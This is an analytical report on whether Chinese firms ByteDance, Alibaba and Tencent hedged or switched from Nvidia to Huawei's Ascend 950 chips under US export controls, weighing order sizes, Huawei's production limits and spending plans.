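This is a low limit for companies that buy tens of thousands of chips. Splitting the work between sites would not necessarily help, because the rule counts data centres together if they are linked to share work. The rule also covers chips already in place. A data centre that was serving Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it may face export restrictions itself. The bureau also made claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind had been legal, but Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

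The rules exempt commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use. ByteDance could presumably keep renting Nvidia chips to choose videos for TikTok users, and Alibaba could rent them to suggest products to its foreign shoppers. If they wanted the same amount of computing power to train a language model or run a chatbot, the data centre would need a licence.

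The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. The bureau considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions.

The rule also covers foreign foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. US rules already treated an advanced logic chip as a restricted data-centre chip unless the foundry or packaging company could show otherwise. The bureau has now removed some of the ways to show this, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. This makes it harder for Chinese designers such as Alibaba's T-Head to have TSMC or another foreign manufacturer make their advanced chips. The change hurts Huawei less because it already relies on SMIC, but other Chinese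 designers may now compete with it for SMIC's capacity.

The November rule came seven months too late to influence the spring orders for the 950PR. For the three firms, it mainly makes foreign data centres a less dependable substitute for the Nvidia chips they can't get at home. Alibaba warned on 19 November that the rule could affect some of its plans to expand data centres abroad and said it was still assessing the consequences, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

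## Did the three firms keep trying to buy Nvidia?

The three firms tried to buy Nvidia chips both before and after they ordered the Ascend 950PR. By October 2026 they had ordered more than $35 billion of Nvidia workstation cards, although Nvidia expected to deliver only a small part of them. So the firms had almost certainly not switched to Huawei by choice. It is harder to tell whether they were hedging or bought Ascend chips only because they had to, since Nvidia's better chips never became freely available in China.

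### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | If Nvidia chips become easier to get | If Nvidia chips become harder to get |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | The firms show little interest and keep buying Huawei | Little changes |
| Hedging | The firms buy from both suppliers and keep up their Huawei orders | They buy more from Huawei, as they had planned for |
| Forced substitution | Nvidia orders return and Huawei orders fall | Huawei orders rise |

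Hedging and forced substitution look much the same when access to Nvidia tightens. The difference would show in Huawei's orders when access loosens, but it never loosened much in 2025 and 2026.

The general shortage of chips further weakens the test. A firm that can't get enough of its first choice will also buy its second choice, whichever company makes it. So buying from both suppliers may not be a deliberate strategy.

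### Holding out for better Nvidia chips in 2025

The firms still wanted Nvidia's H20 after the US agreed to license it again in July 2025, although Chinese officials were urging them not to buy it. Around the start of September, Alibaba, ByteDance and others were asking for reassurance that Nvidia was processing their H20 orders, according to a Reuters story in The Standard. They were also watching the B30A, a weakened Blackwell chip that Nvidia hoped to sell in China. It was likely to cost about twice as much as an H20, but one source said it could be up to six times as powerful, and the firms thought it was a good deal.

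The sources gave two reasons for this interest. Huawei and Cambricon could not supply enough chips, and engineers at Chinese technology firms said Nvidia's performed better. The comments about performance suggest that at least some of the three firms' engineers would still have chosen Nvidia even if Huawei had made more chips.

The firms did turn down one Nvidia product that year, the RTX 6000D, a workstation card for inference priced at about 50,000 yuan ($7,000). According to CP24's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025), it was slower in tests than the RTX 5090, which the US bans from China but grey-market sellers there offered for less than half the price. The three firms were meanwhile waiting for the H20 and hoping for the B30A, so weak demand for the 6000D was no sign that they were losing interest in Nvidia.

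Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that several companies had indicated they would buy tens of thousands of the Nvidia cards, but China's internet regulator then told firms to stop testing them and cancel their orders.

### Orders for two million H200s

After President Trump cleared the H200 for export in December 2025, ByteDance and Alibaba contacted Nvidia about buying it, according to TechNode's *NVIDIA's H200 wins approval but its entry into China remains uncertain* (2025). By the end of the month, Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, with most orders coming from major internet companies, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025). Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock and asked TSMC to make more.

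At the reported price of about $27,000 each, 2 million H200s would cost $54 billion, or four and a half times Huawei's forecast for all its AI chip sales in 2026. The firms considered the price per chip attractive. A module of eight H200s cost about 1.5 million yuan, 25% more than eight H20s had cost, and delivered roughly six times the performance.

It's unclear how firm the H200 orders were. In January two people told Reuters that Nvidia was demanding full payment in advance, with no refunds or cancellations, according to The Standard's *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China*. Nvidia had a reason to want such terms, because it had written off $5.5 billion of inventory after the US stopped H20 sales in 2025. But Nvidia denied the report five days later, saying through a spokesperson that it "would never require customers to pay for products they do not receive", as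 quoted in Business Recorder's *Nvidia says no upfront payment needed for its H200 chips* (2026).

Full prepayment is also doubtful because the orders came to $54 billion, more than twice ByteDance's preliminary budget for AI capital spending in 2026. The 2 million figure is probably what the firms hoped to get. Even the licences the US had granted by May would have covered only about half of it.

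In early January, Chinese officials asked some companies to pause their H200 orders while regulators decided how many domestic chips each buyer would also have to buy. Later that month, China agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s, and the first shipments were meant for three unnamed internet companies, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Wccftech's *China AI giants are now getting the green light* listed ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek among the companies that would gain access, and reported that initial orders could exceed 400,000 chips. None of the chips had arrived by mid-May, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Approves NVIDIA H200 Sales to 10 Chinese Firms* (2026).

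When the three firms ordered the 950PR in the spring, they very likely also had large H200 orders outstanding. That is hard to reconcile with a switch from Nvidia to Huawei. It doesn't fully fit forced substitution either, because the H200 seemed to be on its way for part of the winter, and a firm that saw Huawei purely as a last resort would have had some reason to wait. Ordering both looks more like hedging. But by April the firms had been waiting for almost four months and may have given up on getting H200s in time.

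The three firms could have ordered Ascend chips partly to qualify for Nvidia's H200, if they expected the proposed rule tying H200 purchases to domestic ones. Huawei's orders would then have risen because access to Nvidia was opening, rather than closing as it would under forced substitution. There is no direct evidence that any of the three bought Ascend chips for this reason, but the timing would fit.

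### How much did ByteDance plan to spend on Nvidia?

Two reports from December 2025 differ on ByteDance's planned chip spending for 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance planned to spend 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips alone, up from about 85 billion in 2025, if China got the H200, as Rajan relayed. That budget could change, according to The American Bazaar. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance had set aside 85 billion yuan for AI processors of all kinds in 2026, according to TrendForce.

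The two figures can't both describe the same plan, because one puts ByteDance's spending on Nvidia's chips above the other's total for all AI chips. The Financial Times figure may come from a cautious plan that assumed few H200s would be available that year, and the other from a plan that assumed plenty. Or one of the newspapers may have attached the 85 billion yuan, which appears in both stories, to the wrong year or category.

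The Financial Times also reported that ByteDance would buy 20,000 H200s at about $20,000 each, or $400 million in total, if China approved the sales, according to The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026*. That is far fewer than the roughly 530,000 it would get if it spent the whole 100 billion yuan on H200s at $27,000 each.

This matters for the comparison with ByteDance's plan to spend 40 billion yuan on Ascend chips:

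- If the 100 billion yuan for Nvidia is right, ByteDance planned to spend two and a half times as much on Nvidia as on Huawei.
- If 85 billion yuan was the budget for all processors, Huawei would get almost half of it, leaving at most 45 billion for Nvidia and everyone else.

ByteDance planned to spend heavily on Huawei chips before it could have tested a 950PR sample, and it probably planned to spend at least as much on Nvidia. It appears to have been hedging, though not entirely by choice, since it was reportedly banned from using Nvidia chips in its new Chinese data centres.

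### Training on rented Nvidia chips abroad

The firms could also use Nvidia's best chips without importing them. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia*, the companies typically rented computing power from non-Chinese owners, and such training had grown steadily since the US restricted the H20 in April. The Standard reported that ByteDance was spending billions of dollars leasing capacity overseas.

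For training, Alibaba and ByteDance responded to the loss of Nvidia chips in China mainly by using Nvidia chips abroad. This is strong evidence that they preferred Nvidia for this work, because they were willing to run their most important projects in other companies' foreign data centers.

Inference is harder to move abroad than training. A training job can run for weeks far from any user, but a chatbot has to answer people in China quickly, and sending their data to another country may cause legal problems. So the firms could readily train abroad but still needed chips in China for inference, and the 950PR met that need. Their spring orders from Huawei are therefore weak evidence of which chips they wanted for training.

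The firms' reported Nvidia orders also exclude rented chips, so they understate how much the firms relied on Nvidia, perhaps by a lot.

### Three million workstation cards

The three firms still wanted Nvidia chips after ordering from Huawei, as shown most clearly by their orders for the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that US rules still allowed them to buy. Reuters reported on 20 October 2026, citing two people, that they had ordered more than 3 million of the cards at about $11,400 each. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia planned to send samples in December and begin commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027.

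If the three firms got only the 5% to 10% that one source said Nvidia had warned partners to expect, they would receive:

- At 5%, 3 million × 0.05 = 150,000 cards, worth about $1.7 billion.
- At 10%, 3 million × 0.10 = 300,000 cards, worth about $3.4 billion.

Early deliveries looked even smaller. In November, Bloomberg's sources expected Nvidia to deliver tens of thousands of cards over the next few months, or about 1% of China's $70 billion in orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. The 5% to 10% figure may be higher because it covers a longer period.

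But the percentages are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's production. Chinese customers had ordered more than 6 million cards by October, and another Reuters source said Nvidia could make at most 3 million worldwide in 2027. Sending all 3 million to China would fill nearly half the orders. Either Nvidia intended most of the cards for other countries, or it expected to make far fewer than 3 million.

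The rush looks odd given the firms' response to the RTX 6000D a year earlier. In 2025 buyers thought $7,000 was too much for that card, but in 2026 they ordered millions of its successor at a price more than 60% higher. The two cards perform similarly, according to 권 (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*. By then Nvidia had stopped making the 6000D, and its price in China had doubled.

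According to two Reuters sources cited by Stan, the firms had passed over the 6000D because they hoped the US would allow something better, but they changed course as that hope faded and computing capacity stayed scarce.

Huawei's 950PR had also come onto the market in the meantime. The firms planned to use the RTX cards mainly for inference, which was also what they wanted the 950PR for. If they had come to prefer Huawei, they should have been less interested in a mediocre Nvidia card than they were in 2025, but they were more interested. This is good evidence against switching, though it isn't conclusive, because a firm that preferred the 950PR but couldn't get enough of them might also have ordered the Nvidia card to make up the difference.

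ByteDance and other Chinese companies then found that they could also train AI models by linking large numbers of Nvidia desktop chips, according to Liu's *Nvidia’s Desktop Chips Become China’s Fallback for AI Training*. Early tests showed that this worked for pretraining small models. Pretraining is the stage of training that needs the most computing power, and linking so many weaker chips costs more in electricity and upkeep. 정 (2026) summarised those findings in *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*. With the US restricting their overseas data centres, some companies were now prepared to train on these chips.

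### Why buyers order more than they need

A buyer who expects a shortage has good reason to exaggerate its order. Suppose a firm needs 100,000 cards and Nvidia fills 10% of every order. The firm would have to order a million cards to get the 100,000 it needs. Its rivals have the same incentive, so total orders rise, the share Nvidia can fill falls, and every firm has to exaggerate more.

A firm can also order the same cards from several distributors and plan to cancel whatever it doesn't need. These practices cost little if the seller asks for no deposit but much more if buyers have to pay in advance, which is why the disputed payment terms for the H200 matter.

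By early December, Chinese customers had ordered more than 10 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, up from just over 6 million in October, while Nvidia planned to make 6 million over the next one to two years, according to 정, who cited The Information. Orders grew after Nvidia warned that it would fill only a small part of the existing ones, much as one would expect if buyers were exaggerating their demand. But real demand may also have grown, because in the same weeks the US tightened its rules on overseas computing and companies learned that they could train on the cards.

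Tencent's budget provides a rough check. Tencent originally planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, or about $4.4 billion, one source said in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). If it had placed a third of the three firms' orders, it would have asked for a million RTX cards, at a cost of $11.4 billion. So either Tencent ordered much less than a third, or it ordered far more than it expected to pay for. ("At least" leaves some room for a bigger budget, but probably not one more than twice as big.)

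At least one order was a real contract. According to 권, a Shenzhen-listed company disclosed on 13 October that it had agreed to buy 20,000 of the cards, and warned that shortages or foreign restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery.

The table compares the large Nvidia orders with what the buyers received. The values for the H200 and for the December total are the number of chips multiplied by the reported price.

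| When reported | Chip | Who ordered | Size of orders | What reached mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 | Chinese firms, including the three | At least $16 billion | Some, before the US required licences |
| December 2025 | H200 | Chinese firms, mostly internet companies | More than 2 million, $54 billion | About 20,000 by August 2026 and somewhat more by November |
| October 2026 | RTX PRO 5500 | The three firms | More than 3 million, over $35 billion | None yet, with samples due in December |
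| December 2026 | RTX PRO 5500 | All Chinese customers | More than 10 million, about $110 billion | None in commercial quantities |

The December total includes the October orders, so the two rows should not be added together.

Buyers had similar reasons to exaggerate their orders for Ascend chips. ByteDance knew from its 910B order in 2024 that Huawei might deliver late. All three firms' enquiries in late April 2026 are especially suspect because the chips were already scarce.

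The bulk orders that The Information reported at the start of April are probably less inflated. They totalled hundreds of thousands of chips, and Huawei planned to ship 750,000 that year, so the buyers could reasonably hope to get most of what they ordered. The $12 billion revenue forecast is even more reliable, because it depended mainly on how many chips Huawei could make.

Huawei's $12 billion is therefore more fairly compared with the $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion of Nvidia cards that the three firms might actually receive, though Huawei's figure also includes its other customers. By that measure, Huawei could well have been the bigger supplier to the three firms within China, even if they would rather have bought from Nvidia. Comparing Huawei's figure with the firms' $35 billion of Nvidia orders would misleadingly suggest that they wanted Nvidia three times as much.

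### Moving the 2027 budgets

In early December 2026, the three firms were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic suppliers, four people told Reuters. The US had just restricted the overseas data centres where the firms rented Nvidia chips. None had decided how much to move, because they were waiting to see how strictly the US would enforce the new rule.

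Two sources said Tencent might shift up to half of its budget for buying or renting Nvidia hardware. It had planned to spend 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips, and half of that would be 15 billion yuan, or about $2.2 billion. The upper limit could be higher, because the budget also covers rental and other equipment. Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware overseas, and both Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar changes.

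The US closed off a source of Nvidia chips, and within weeks the firms began to move money to Chinese ones, which is the closest match so far to forced substitution. Tencent's sources said it would move most of the budget if it lost access to Nvidia altogether. If the firms had preferred domestic chips, they would not have waited for Washington before deciding how many to buy.

A hedging firm might well have done the same, since firms keep a second supplier so they can turn to it when the first one fails. But the three firms don't seem to have had enough spare supply to switch easily. The sources said that domestic production couldn't keep up with demand, and that Tencent's overall spending would probably fall in 2027. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the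 US rule, "It sets everyone back in China."

Some of the money for domestic chips may go to chips that the firms design themselves or to Chinese suppliers other than Huawei. Tencent still planned to spend at least half of the original budget on Nvidia's chips unless it lost access to Nvidia completely.

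## Could Huawei deliver what was ordered?

Huawei probably could not deliver everything its customers ordered in 2026. Its target of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs was large enough to cover the bulk orders that the three firms placed in the spring, but in mid-September Huawei still said the number on the market was not large. Huawei depended on SMIC for logic dies and on a small supply of fast memory for its better chips, and many other customers wanted the same chips.

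### From wafer to logic die

SMIC prints the Ascend 950's circuits on silicon wafers using a 7 nm-class process called N+3. It lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, so it has to print the finest patterns in several passes with older equipment. This slows production and raises costs.

Output also depends on yield, the share of dies that work. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and if defects are random, yield falls exponentially with die area. Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%. The table applies the same defect rate to Huawei's AI chips, each of which needs two logic dies.

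| Chip | Size of each logic die | Yield | Working dies per wafer | Chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | About 665 mm² | 18% | 14 | 7 |
| Ascend 950 | About 400 mm² | 35% | 50 | 25 |

The 70% is an assumption, and Huawei can sell some imperfect dies in its lower grades, so the real numbers could be quite different. But at any similar defect rate, the smaller dies give Huawei several times as many chips from each wafer. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei shrank the dies, even though it left less silicon for arithmetic. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, so the 950 series relies on SMIC much more heavily than the 910C did.

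Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.07 million Ascend 950s across both versions in 2026. At 25 chips per wafer, with one chip in five lost in packaging, that would take about 4,500 wafers a month. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC aims to increase its 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies it started from about 20,000. On these rough numbers, the Ascend 950 would need less than a quarter of that starting capacity.

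The rest was in use, because Huawei's phones need advanced chips too. On 29 September a reporter asked Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, how the company divided its supply between phones and AI. Yu said that China's advanced chip capacity could not keep up with demand, but that Huawei could broadly meet its current needs for phones.

Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, and their chips take up a lot of wafers. At the 70% yield, 10 million phone chips need about 31,000 wafers, enough for almost 800,000 Ascend 950s before packaging losses. If the phone chips and AI processors are made on the same production lines, Huawei could make many more AI processors by selling fewer phones, provided it could also get the memory.

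### An eight-month production cycle

JP Morgan estimates that SMIC and the packaging firms take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, Tom's Hardware reported. TSMC's customers wait about three months for chips made on similar processes.

If SMIC had started a wafer on 3 April, the day The Information reported the three firms' bulk orders, the chips would have been ready in early December. Wafers started after April would not have become finished chips until 2027. Huawei therefore had to commit to most of its 2026 output before DeepSeek released V4. When demand rose after the release, Huawei could do little that year except choose which customers got the chips already in production.

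The long cycle may also explain why the 950PR was slow to reach the market. Reports that mass production began in March or April could mean that finished chips were coming off the line in volume, or that SMIC had started making them in volume. If they meant the latter, the first large batches would not have been ready until November or December. (Some chips were clearly finished earlier, since Huawei sent out samples in January and put its Atlas 350 card on sale in March.)

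### Why memory is the tighter limit

Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than logic dies, the main limit on Huawei's production. South Korean and American companies dominate the market for advanced HBM, and the US restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, and a smaller one, XMC, were only beginning to produce HBM in quantity.

For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI matched each Ascend chip with the memory that Huawei could get for it:

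| Chip | Type of memory | Likely source | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably similar to LPDDR | CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Older HBM | Foreign stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newer HBM | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newer HBM | Smuggling in 2026 | 80,000 |

The 950PR eases the shortage because it probably uses no HBM. By early 2026 CXMT was making enough LPDDR, the memory used in phones and laptops, for hundreds of thousands of 950PRs.

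Huawei would have needed 72 million GB of HBM to give each of those 750,000 chips 96 GB, as in the smaller version of the 950DT. That is more than three times the 23 million GB needed for the 240,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to build with Chinese HBM. By accepting slower memory in the 950PR, Huawei could make that chip in bulk and keep its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

This also means HBM is unlikely to have limited production of the 950PR. If Huawei missed its target for that chip, the more likely causes are a shortage of SMIC wafers, poor yields, the long production cycle or packaging problems.

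### How reliable is Epoch AI's estimate?

The 910C figure rests on a calculation of how much foreign memory Huawei had left:

- Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks of 16 GB each, or 208 million GB. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, which gives 166 million GB.
- Huawei then made roughly 300,000 of the older 910B with 64 GB each and 610,000 of the 910C with 128 GB each. Allowing for a fifth of the chips failing in packaging, these used about 122 million GB.
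- The remaining 45 million GB is enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs after the same losses.
- Epoch AI assumes that memory smuggled in 2025 went into that year's chips and saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If Huawei got 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, the remainder would be enough for 150,000 chips rather than 280,000.

Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled HBM highly speculative. It attributed the unusually high revenue of two Samsung distributors allegedly involved in the smuggling to HBM sales, and converted that revenue into gigabytes at $15 each. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) cites sources who said that HBM typically costs several times as much on China's grey market as elsewhere. If the distributors themselves charged more than $15 a gigabyte,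 that revenue represents less memory than Epoch AI estimated, and Huawei could make fewer chips with it.

The estimate for Chinese HBM depends mostly on timing. Epoch AI uses figures from SemiAnalysis, in which CXMT starts 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 30,000 a month in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 only at the end of the year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished Ascend chip. Together these assumptions cut the 2026 estimate by three quarters. If CXMT expanded a few months sooner or later, the number of 950DTs could change a lot.

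The 750,000 figure for the 950PR is different because it is Huawei's reported target, which Epoch AI took from Tom's Hardware. The model suggests that enough memory was available to meet the target, but it is not independent evidence that Huawei met it. Epoch AI notes that its total is close to the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. The Journal's figure gives the total some support, but it also describes what Huawei planned.

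### The total in H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly double its estimate of 800,000 for 2025. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei.

Epoch AI compares computing power by dividing each chip's FP8 speed (16-bit speed for the 910C) by that of an H100. By this measure, Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output is equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's range.

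At half an H100 each, Huawei's planned 950PRs would equal:

750,000 × 0.5 = 375,000 H100s

They would therefore make up half of Huawei's chips but only about 43% of its computing power. Even this assumes that every chip reaches the full speed of the 950 series. If they were all the grade Huawei uses in the Atlas 350, the total would be a little under 300,000.

On paper, 100,000 950PRs would give a firm the arithmetic throughput of 40,000 to 50,000 H100s. That would be useful for running chatbots, but modest for companies that had been trying to order hundreds of thousands of H200s.

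### The shortage in the second half of 2026

Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out there by late August. The large internet firms had mostly declined to buy this chip a year earlier. Strong demand was presumably one reason it sold out, but Huawei was also running out of the foreign memory it needed to make more, so the chip could have sold out even without a rise in demand.

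Prices were rising too. Reuters' sources gave these figures in September:

| Card | Earlier price | September price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | About 60,000 yuan in January | More than 80,000 yuan | About a third |
| Ascend 910C | About 90,000 yuan in January | More than 110,000 yuan | More than a fifth |
| Ascend 950DT | About 170,000–210,000 yuan in July | More than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) | 20–50% |

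The July prices for the 950DT are calculated from the reported increase. Reuters attributed the price rises to the cost of HBM. This makes sense for the 910C and the 950DT, but the 950PR's price rose by a larger percentage than the 910C's, even though the 950PR probably uses cheaper memory. A shortage of the chips themselves or a rise in the price of ordinary memory may have contributed.

At its new price of more than $37,000, the 950DT would cost almost as much as Nvidia's far more powerful B300, so the main reason to buy it would be that Chinese firms can't get the B300.

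Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gave the clearest statement about supply when he met journalists on 17 September. He said the 950PR was on the market, but not in large volume. Supernodes with the 950DT were still in testing, and he expected Huawei to supply them at scale around the end of the year or early in 2027. He said Huawei was selling as many chips as it could make, and he urged its suppliers to expand faster. In its summary, the Chinese news outlet Jiemian said Xu believed that supply, no longer demand, was holding Ascend back.

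Huawei benefits from saying that demand exceeds supply, but Xu had less reason to understate how many 950PRs it had shipped, so that part of his account is more convincing. If Huawei had been shipping at an even rate toward 750,000 from July to December, it would have shipped more than 300,000 by the time he spoke, and it is hard to see why he would call that "not large". Huawei may always have planned to ship most of the chips late in the year, but his remark makes it less likely that the company met the target.

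Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes by September, but Xu linked that number to the older 384-chip model, which uses the 910C, so it can't be used to estimate deliveries of the 950PR.

Xu also said that Huawei had no plans for a full expansion abroad because it was still far from meeting demand at home. It had supplied very small quantities to a few countries that badly needed the chips. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported this as a decision to postpone the worldwide launch. Keeping the chips in China would have freed few for the three firms, since very few were going abroad.

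### The first 950DT clusters

A cluster of 950DTs for foreign customers opened in the southern port city of Shantou in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The site is next to a landing station for undersea cables. Customers abroad send queries to China and get answers back, so Huawei can serve them without exporting chips.

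ServerNews calls the Shantou cluster the first 950DT cluster, but it also describes one in Shanghai, with room for 1,024 chips, that Huawei and the local branch of China Telecom launched in September. Shantou may be the first meant for foreign users, or the Shanghai system may have been a test installation.

Either way, these are small projects. The Shantou cluster cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million). At September's price, that would buy at most 4,000 cards, even if the operator spent the whole budget on them. The cluster confirms that Huawei had begun to deliver the 950DT by November, but it is too small to show much about how quickly Huawei could make more.

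### Who else wanted the chips?

The largest reported order from a single customer was DeepSeek's, for 160,000 950DTs. AsiaAI.FYI reported that the chips were for a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, while ServerNews, citing Bloomberg, describes a plan to deploy at least that many. Neither reports that Huawei had delivered them. The order is half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026, so DeepSeek would almost certainly have to wait until 2027 for some of its chips.

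Four days later, Reuters reported a price of 250,000 yuan a card. At that price, the order would cost about $6 billion, more than twice its estimated value. DeepSeek may have negotiated a large discount, or the estimate may be out of date or cover bare chips rather than complete cards.

Huawei was also building an even larger cluster. Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026), which carries the company's own summary of Xu's meeting with journalists, states that the cluster of 256,000 cards was "being deployed and tested". It uses Huawei's newest supernodes, which were designed for the 950DT. The summary does not identify the cluster's owner.

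If that cluster is separate from DeepSeek's order, together they would need 416,000 chips, nearly 100,000 more than Epoch AI's estimate for the year. But the two may overlap, and a cluster that Huawei is still deploying could contain only a fraction of its planned cards.

Huawei's own cloud division also competes for the chips. It planned to offer clusters of 1,024 Ascend 950 cards in China from 30 September and worldwide from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The division did not say how many clusters it would run. A hundred clusters would take about 102,000 cards, nearly a tenth of the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026.

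These claims on Huawei's supply are mostly for the 950DT, while the three firms' spring orders were for the 950PR. Each 950DT uses two logic dies that could have gone into a 950PR, but the HBM shortage limits how many dies Huawei can divert to the 950DT. DeepSeek's order is therefore a bigger problem for firms that want 950DTs for training than for those waiting for 950PRs.

Alibaba also needs memory for its own chips, which leaves less for the chips Huawei sells to Alibaba and others. Epoch AI expects Alibaba and other companies to compete with Huawei for Chinese HBM. Partly for this reason, it assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's supply will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

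Some buyers also risked receiving their 950DT chips after the successor, the 960DT, had gone on sale. Huawei planned to have the 960DT ready in the first quarter of 2027.

### How many 950PRs reached the three firms?

None of Huawei's autumn statements or the press reports on the shortage gives the number of 950PRs delivered to ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent.

The best clue is Huawei's rank among ByteDance's suppliers. Reuters' three sources said in September that Huawei was ByteDance's largest domestic supplier, followed by Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX. One of them said Iluvatar had doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 processors for the year. If the sources were ranking suppliers by number of chips, Huawei must have shipped more than 100,000 to ByteDance. But they may have meant spending or orders, and some of Huawei's chips would have been 910Cs.

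The same report suggests that ByteDance was still short of chips. Iluvatar had diverted processors meant for its own use to help meet ByteDance's needs. If Huawei had been delivering everything ByteDance wanted, ByteDance would have had less reason to take so many chips from a much smaller supplier.

Huawei probably had a better chance of meeting its $12 billion revenue forecast than its customers' delivery schedules. At January's prices, 750,000 950PRs would bring in 45 billion yuan and 430,000 910Cs another 38.7 billion. The total is about $12.5 billion at September's exchange rate, so Huawei could reach the forecast without selling any 950DTs. The 950PR would account for 54% of this revenue, which fits what Wu's sources said about it making up most of the orders.

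At September's prices, the same chips would be worth about $16 billion. Many customers had presumably agreed on a price before the increase, so Huawei would not have collected the full amount. If every customer had paid September's prices, Huawei could have shipped a quarter fewer chips than planned and still earned its $12 billion.

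## What do the orders show about each firm's computing plans?

The Huawei orders played a different role in each firm's plans. ByteDance needed so much capacity that it was buying from several Chinese chipmakers. Alibaba expected its own chips to replace most outside purchases after 2027. Tencent depended on Huawei more than on any other Chinese supplier. All three probably wanted Huawei's chips for inference in China and Nvidia's for most of their training, although Alibaba had begun training on its own chips.

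### ByteDance

ByteDance planned to spend far more than the other two, but reports of its budget differ widely. By May, Feng's sources put its planned capital spending for 2026 at more than 200 billion yuan (about $29 billion). Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported on 27 May that the company was discussing up to $70 billion, citing people familiar with the matter. That would be more than double its 2025 spending, and much of the money would come from its 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion.

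The $70 billion was the top of a range under discussion, so it is less firm than a budget. The two reports may also cover different kinds of spending, since Feng's sources started from a plan for AI spending alone.

Huawei's apparent share depends on the total used. The table compares each total with ByteDance's reported plan to buy 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) of Ascend chips.

| ByteDance's spending for 2026 | Status | Ascend plan as a share |
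|---|---|---|
| 160 billion yuan | Preliminary plan | 25% |
| More than 200 billion yuan | Revised plan, reported in May | Less than 20% |
| Up to $70 billion | Under discussion in May | 8% |

The 8% in the last row is Huawei's share of ByteDance's capital spending, not of its chip supply. Capital spending also pays for buildings, power supplies, cooling, networks, memory and ordinary processors. ByteDance publishes no breakdown, but Tencent includes computers, software, data centres, land, offices and intellectual property in its own capital spending, according to its *Announcement of the Results* (2026) for the first half of the year.

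Some of ByteDance's money probably also goes to data centres abroad, where it has little reason to install Huawei chips. A made-up example shows how much these things matter:

- If half of the $70 billion paid for AI accelerators, the Ascend plan would be 5.6 ÷ 35 = 16% of accelerator spending.
- If half of those accelerators were for use in China, it would be 5.6 ÷ 17.5 = 32% of accelerator spending there.

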